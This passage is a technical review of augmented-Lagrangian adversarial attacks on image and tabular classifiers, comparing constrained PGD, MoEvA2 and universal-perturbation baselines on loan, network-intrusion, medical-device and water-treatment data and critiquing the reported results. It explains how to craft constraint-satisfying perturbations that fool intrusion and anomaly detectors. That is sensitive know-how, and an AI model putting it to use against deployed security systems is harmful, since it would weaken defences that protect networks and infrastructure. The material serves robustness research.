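The weight ρ can stay small because the multiplier λ can offset the slope of the loss instead. At the best point, the slope of the two constraint terms, λ + ρ(u − v), has to offset the slope of the loss, which is about 2. If λ is 0, the squared penalty must supply all of this, so u − v has to be about 2/ρ, and reducing the violation to 0.04 would take a ρ of about 44. Once λ is 2, u − v can be zero for any ρ. *CausalWrap* (2026), which concerns synthetic tables that obey causal rules, cites the general result that,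 under standard conditions on the constraints, a bounded weight is enough once the multipliers approach their true values.

The correct multiplier also removes the zigzag that a large fixed weight produces. On the line u = v with λ = 2, the gradient is (3, −1) − 2 · (1, −1) = (1, 1), which points along the line. With a fixed weight of 5, only about 23% of each step went along it.

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, applied the method to image models, with a single multiplier for the condition that the network must misclassify the image. The textbook version was too slow because it solves a whole optimisation problem between updates to the multiplier. They updated the multiplier after every gradient step instead, but this made it jump to very high values. They prevented these jumps by averaging, with a weight of 10% on each new value and 90%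 on the old ones. On one digit image, the final change had a length of 1.71 with averaging and 2.13 without.

The new attack needed far fewer gradient evaluations than the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a constant. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the Carlini-Wagner attack used about 7,200 per image and its median change had a length of 0.57. The new attack used 1,000, and its median change had a length of 0.35. On small images, the search still found smaller changes by one measure of visual difference, but it took more than six times as much computation. These results show that adjusting the weights can replace a search when there is one constraint, but tabular data has many.

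### One multiplier for each constraint

Constrained PGD looks for the highest loss within a budget. Nishad and colleagues look for the smallest change that works:

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to g(x + δ) ≤ b and y · f(x + δ) ≤ −0.0001

The functions in g express the feature constraints, and b holds their limits. The sign of the network's raw output f decides the predicted class, and y is the correct class, +1 or −1. The product y · f is negative when the network misclassifies the input.

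The augmented Lagrangian is simplest for equalities, so they turn each inequality into one by adding a slack variable φ, a number that may not be negative:

g(x + δ) + φ − b = 0

If the limit is 1,500 bytes per packet and a record has 1,400, the slack is 100. A record with 1,600 would need a slack of −100, which the rule forbids, so a violation of 100 remains. The program doesn't have to search for the slack. Setting the derivative to zero gives its best value directly, and what remains of the constraint is

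ζ = max( g(x + δ) − b, −λ/ρ )

The attack then minimises

½‖δ‖² + Σ λζ + ½ Σ ρζ²

plus the same two terms for misclassification, with a multiplier and weight of their own. Each multiplier changes by ρζ. Suppose that λ is 50 and ρ is 1 for the packet limit:

| Bytes per packet | ζ | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 100 | 150 |
| 1,480 | −20 | 30 |
| 1,400 | −50 | 0 |

The multiplier increases while the record violates the constraint and decreases, to a minimum of zero, while the record satisfies it with a margin. A constraint that does not limit the attack therefore drops out of the objective automatically.

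The attack starts from the unaltered record with multipliers close to zero and every ρ at 1, then repeats three operations:

1. It moves δ one gradient step, which lowers the objective.
2. It updates every multiplier.
3. At regular intervals, it multiplies ρ by a factor above 1 for each constraint that the record still breaks, up to a cap such as 10,000.

The attack returns the best change found at any step. To compare it with attacks that have a budget, Nishad and colleagues allow the program to shrink a copy of δ to fit the budget and test that copy. The search continues from the original δ.

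The printed version for single records differs from this description, probably because of misprints. It takes the larger of the cap and the raised weight where it should take the smaller, so the first increase would raise every ρ to at least the cap. It also raises the weights of constraints that already hold.

### One change for many records

Nishad and colleagues mainly studied universal perturbations, in which the attacker adds the same change to every record. They computed the change from 400 records and tested it on 3,000 others, with a budget of 0.4. The two baselines were UAP, the original universal attack for image models, which ignores constraints, and ConAML, which extends UAP to linear constraints. The table gives joint rates on the test records in per cent.

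| Data | Features | New attack | ConAML | UAP | Speed-up over the faster baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (LCLD) | 47 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46× |
| Network intrusions | 76 | 58.3 | 10.3 | 4.4 | 53× |
| Medical devices | 45 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 0.0 | 93× |
| Water treatment | 51 | 49.6 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 108× |
| Water distribution | 123 | 12.2 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 121× |

They claim gains of 2.90 to 47.90 points over the stronger baseline and a speed-up of at least 45 times, though their own figures for network intrusions give a gain of 48.0 points. The speed-up probably has little to do with the adjusted weights. UAP and ConAML process the 400 records one at a time, with up to 30 passes of 20 steps for each, while the new attack processes all 400 together at each of its 600 steps. The number of gradients is about the same, but parallel hardware can compute them much faster when the records are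 processed together.

The loan result is low because a universal perturbation makes the same change to every loan, and no penalty weight can alter that. If it adds $1,000 to every loan at 1% a month, the instalment has to rise by $33.21 for a 36-month loan and by $22.24 for a 60-month loan. A single instalment change cannot match both, so the perturbation must either keep the loan amount nearly the same or break the instalment equation for one group.

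The two water datasets are a weak test of the constraints. They don't list any relations between features, so Nishad and colleagues derived one from the data, a weighted sum of the features that is close to zero in normal records. An altered record passes if its sum is at most one standard deviation above the normal average. The rule has no lower limit, and if the sums follow a bell curve, about 16% of unaltered normal records break it. A universal perturbation shifts the sum by the same amount in every record, so the rule limits only that amount.

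All the attacked records were normal and had been classified correctly by the network, so a successful attack makes normal traffic look like an intrusion and causes a false alarm. In the earlier experiments on botnets and phishing links, the attacker disguised something harmful, which may be harder or easier.

### One change for each record

The version for single records is closer to constrained PGD. Nishad and colleagues compared it with plain PGD and MoEvA2, all at a budget of 0.4. MoEvA2 ran either for 300 iterations, keeping 64 candidates and creating 32 new ones in each, or for 625 iterations, keeping 640 and creating 320. The table gives joint rates in per cent.

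| Data | PGD, 300 | New attack, 300 | MoEvA2, 300 | New attack, 625 | MoEvA2, 625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (LCLD) | 0.0 | 45.2 | 19.4 | 56.6 | 69.4 |
| Network intrusions | 2.2 | 83.8 | 63.4 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Medical devices | 12.6 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 97.4 | 97.0 |
| Water treatment | 32.8 | 91.2 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| Water distribution | 1.0 | 25.6 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 28.0 |

The new attack beat the small search on all five datasets. The large search beat the new attack by 12.8 points on the loans and came within about a point of it on the other four datasets. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 records per dataset, so a one-point difference is five records and means little. The new attack's rate also fell slightly on two datasets when it ran for longer, although an attack that keeps its best result should not get worse with more steps.

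These results are still good for a gradient attack. The large search creates 200,000 candidates per record, while the new attack takes 625 gradient steps. On the network intrusion data, each iteration of the new attack took 7.6 milliseconds on a CPU, compared with 554 for the search. On the loan data, the times were 326 and 2,030 milliseconds.

The 45.2% on loans is not directly comparable to the 9.85% that constrained PGD reached in 2021. The 45.2% came from an attack with twice the budget on a different type of network, and the two studies may not have counted valid loans in the same way.

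### Equalities, whole numbers and jumps

The attack accepts any constraint of the form g(x) ≤ b if g is differentiable. An equality has to be written as two inequalities, one for each direction, and in practice both need a tolerance. For example, the loan instalment would have to be at most one cent above the formula's value and at most one cent below it. In the two-feature example, u ≤ v would get a multiplier of 2 and v ≤ u a multiplier of 0.

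Hitting such a narrow band with gradient steps is as hard as before. On the loan and network intrusion data, Nishad and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that divides each feature's step by the recent size of its gradient. Their step size was 0.01, which is $16 for an instalment with a range of $1,600. Adam's steps shrink when the gradient keeps changing direction, but nothing in the algorithm brings them down to a cent, and the attack has no repair step to overwrite the instalment.

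The algorithm has no step for rounding whole-number or categorical features to valid values, and the paper does not mention either kind of feature. With a budget of 0.4, the attack can change a 36-month loan to 45.6 months, which counts as a success unless the constraints also restrict the term. Similarly, many features in the water data record the state of pumps and valves, and the attack may leave a pump 30% on. The published joint rates therefore overstate, by an unknown amount, how often the attack would succeed if its outputs had to remain valid after rounding.

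Larger weights do not help when a constraint has no slope. For an exclusive-or column, the multiplier would rise in every round, but a weight of 10,000 times a slope of zero is still zero. If the user writes an if-then rule as "more than zero slashes", a tiny fraction of a slash satisfies it, so the violation is zero and the multiplier stops rising.

Units also remain a problem. If a step leaves an instalment $55 wrong and ρ = 1, the multiplier rises by 55 at once, which is probably far more than is needed to enforce the constraint. The algorithm can raise ρ but never lower it, so the user has to rescale each constraint beforehand. Rescaling would be essential for the botnet data, where a byte total has a range of 2.1 billion. Nishad and colleagues did not test that dataset, where 360 penalties may conflict and constrained PGD failed completely.

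A high ρ also forces the attack to take short steps. For a rule like u ≤ v, plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 becomes unstable once ρ exceeds 100, a hundredth of the suggested cap. This may explain why, according to the paper's appendix, Nishad and colleagues kept the penalty fixed at 1 on the medical and water datasets (three of the five), where they used plain steps. If "penalty" there means ρ, the attack adjusted only the multipliers on those datasets.

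### Comparing fixed and adjusted weights

A test of fixed weights would change the weights and nothing else. The new attack differs from constrained PGD in several other ways:

| | Constrained PGD | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | highest loss within the budget | smallest change that fools the network |
| Classifier term | usually cross-entropy | the network's raw output |
| Constraint terms | penalty with a weight of 1 | multiplier and squared penalty for each constraint |
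| Record returned | from the last step | from the best step |

Each difference could affect the results. Unlike the gradient of cross-entropy, the gradient of a raw output does not shrink when the network is confident. Once the network is wrong by a sufficient margin, the new attack's classifier term stops changing, so the attack gains nothing by breaking another constraint to push the output further. Constrained PGD keeps raising the loss even after the network has changed its answer. Dogoulis and colleagues ran constrained PGD and CAPGD on loan data in the same year, but they included no attack with adjusted weights, so their results do not show how much adjusting the weights helps.

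Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning should stop using fixed penalty weights for non-negotiable requirements. One of their examples minimises cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, subject to a limit on sin x. If the limit is 0.5, the best valid point is π/6, where cos x is 0.87. But the weighted sum cos x + c · sin x is lowest at one end of the range whatever c is, so no fixed weight leads to π/6.

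This argument does not apply to constrained PGD, which penalises only the amount by which a record breaks a rule. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties. In their example, the penalty would be c · max(0, sin x − 0.5), and π/6 becomes the best point if c is above 1.73. If c is between 0.58, the Lagrange multiplier at π/6, and 1.73, then π/6 is the best point in its neighbourhood, but the invalid point π/2 scores better. A fixed weight can therefore work in principle, but it may have to be several times the multiplier, and a large weight brings back the zigzag.

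In tests by Ramirez and colleagues, adjusted multipliers reached the right answer in the cosine example only when a controller damped their swings strongly enough. In an easier classification task, they met a required level across step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, while none of the fixed weights on the same grid did.

The same paper points to a simple way to measure how much the adjustment contributes. Fixed weights are the special case in which the multipliers' step size is zero, so one could freeze the multipliers and ρ in the new attack and leave everything else unchanged. Nishad and colleagues do not report such a run.

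### Attacks from 2026

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) adds a variable of this kind to existing attacks on image models to enforce a limit on the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. This constrains the size of the change, which the projection already controls in constrained PGD, but not the relations between features.

For network traffic, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, use no penalty weights. They divide the features into three groups. The attack changes the first group within its permitted ranges, recalculates the second from the first, and leaves the third unchanged. An average that depends on a total and a count is therefore correct after every recalculation, with no multiplier to estimate. This works where some features determine others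 exactly. A limit such as 1,500 bytes per packet doesn't determine any feature's value, so an attack that only recalculates would still need a range, a penalty or a check to enforce it.
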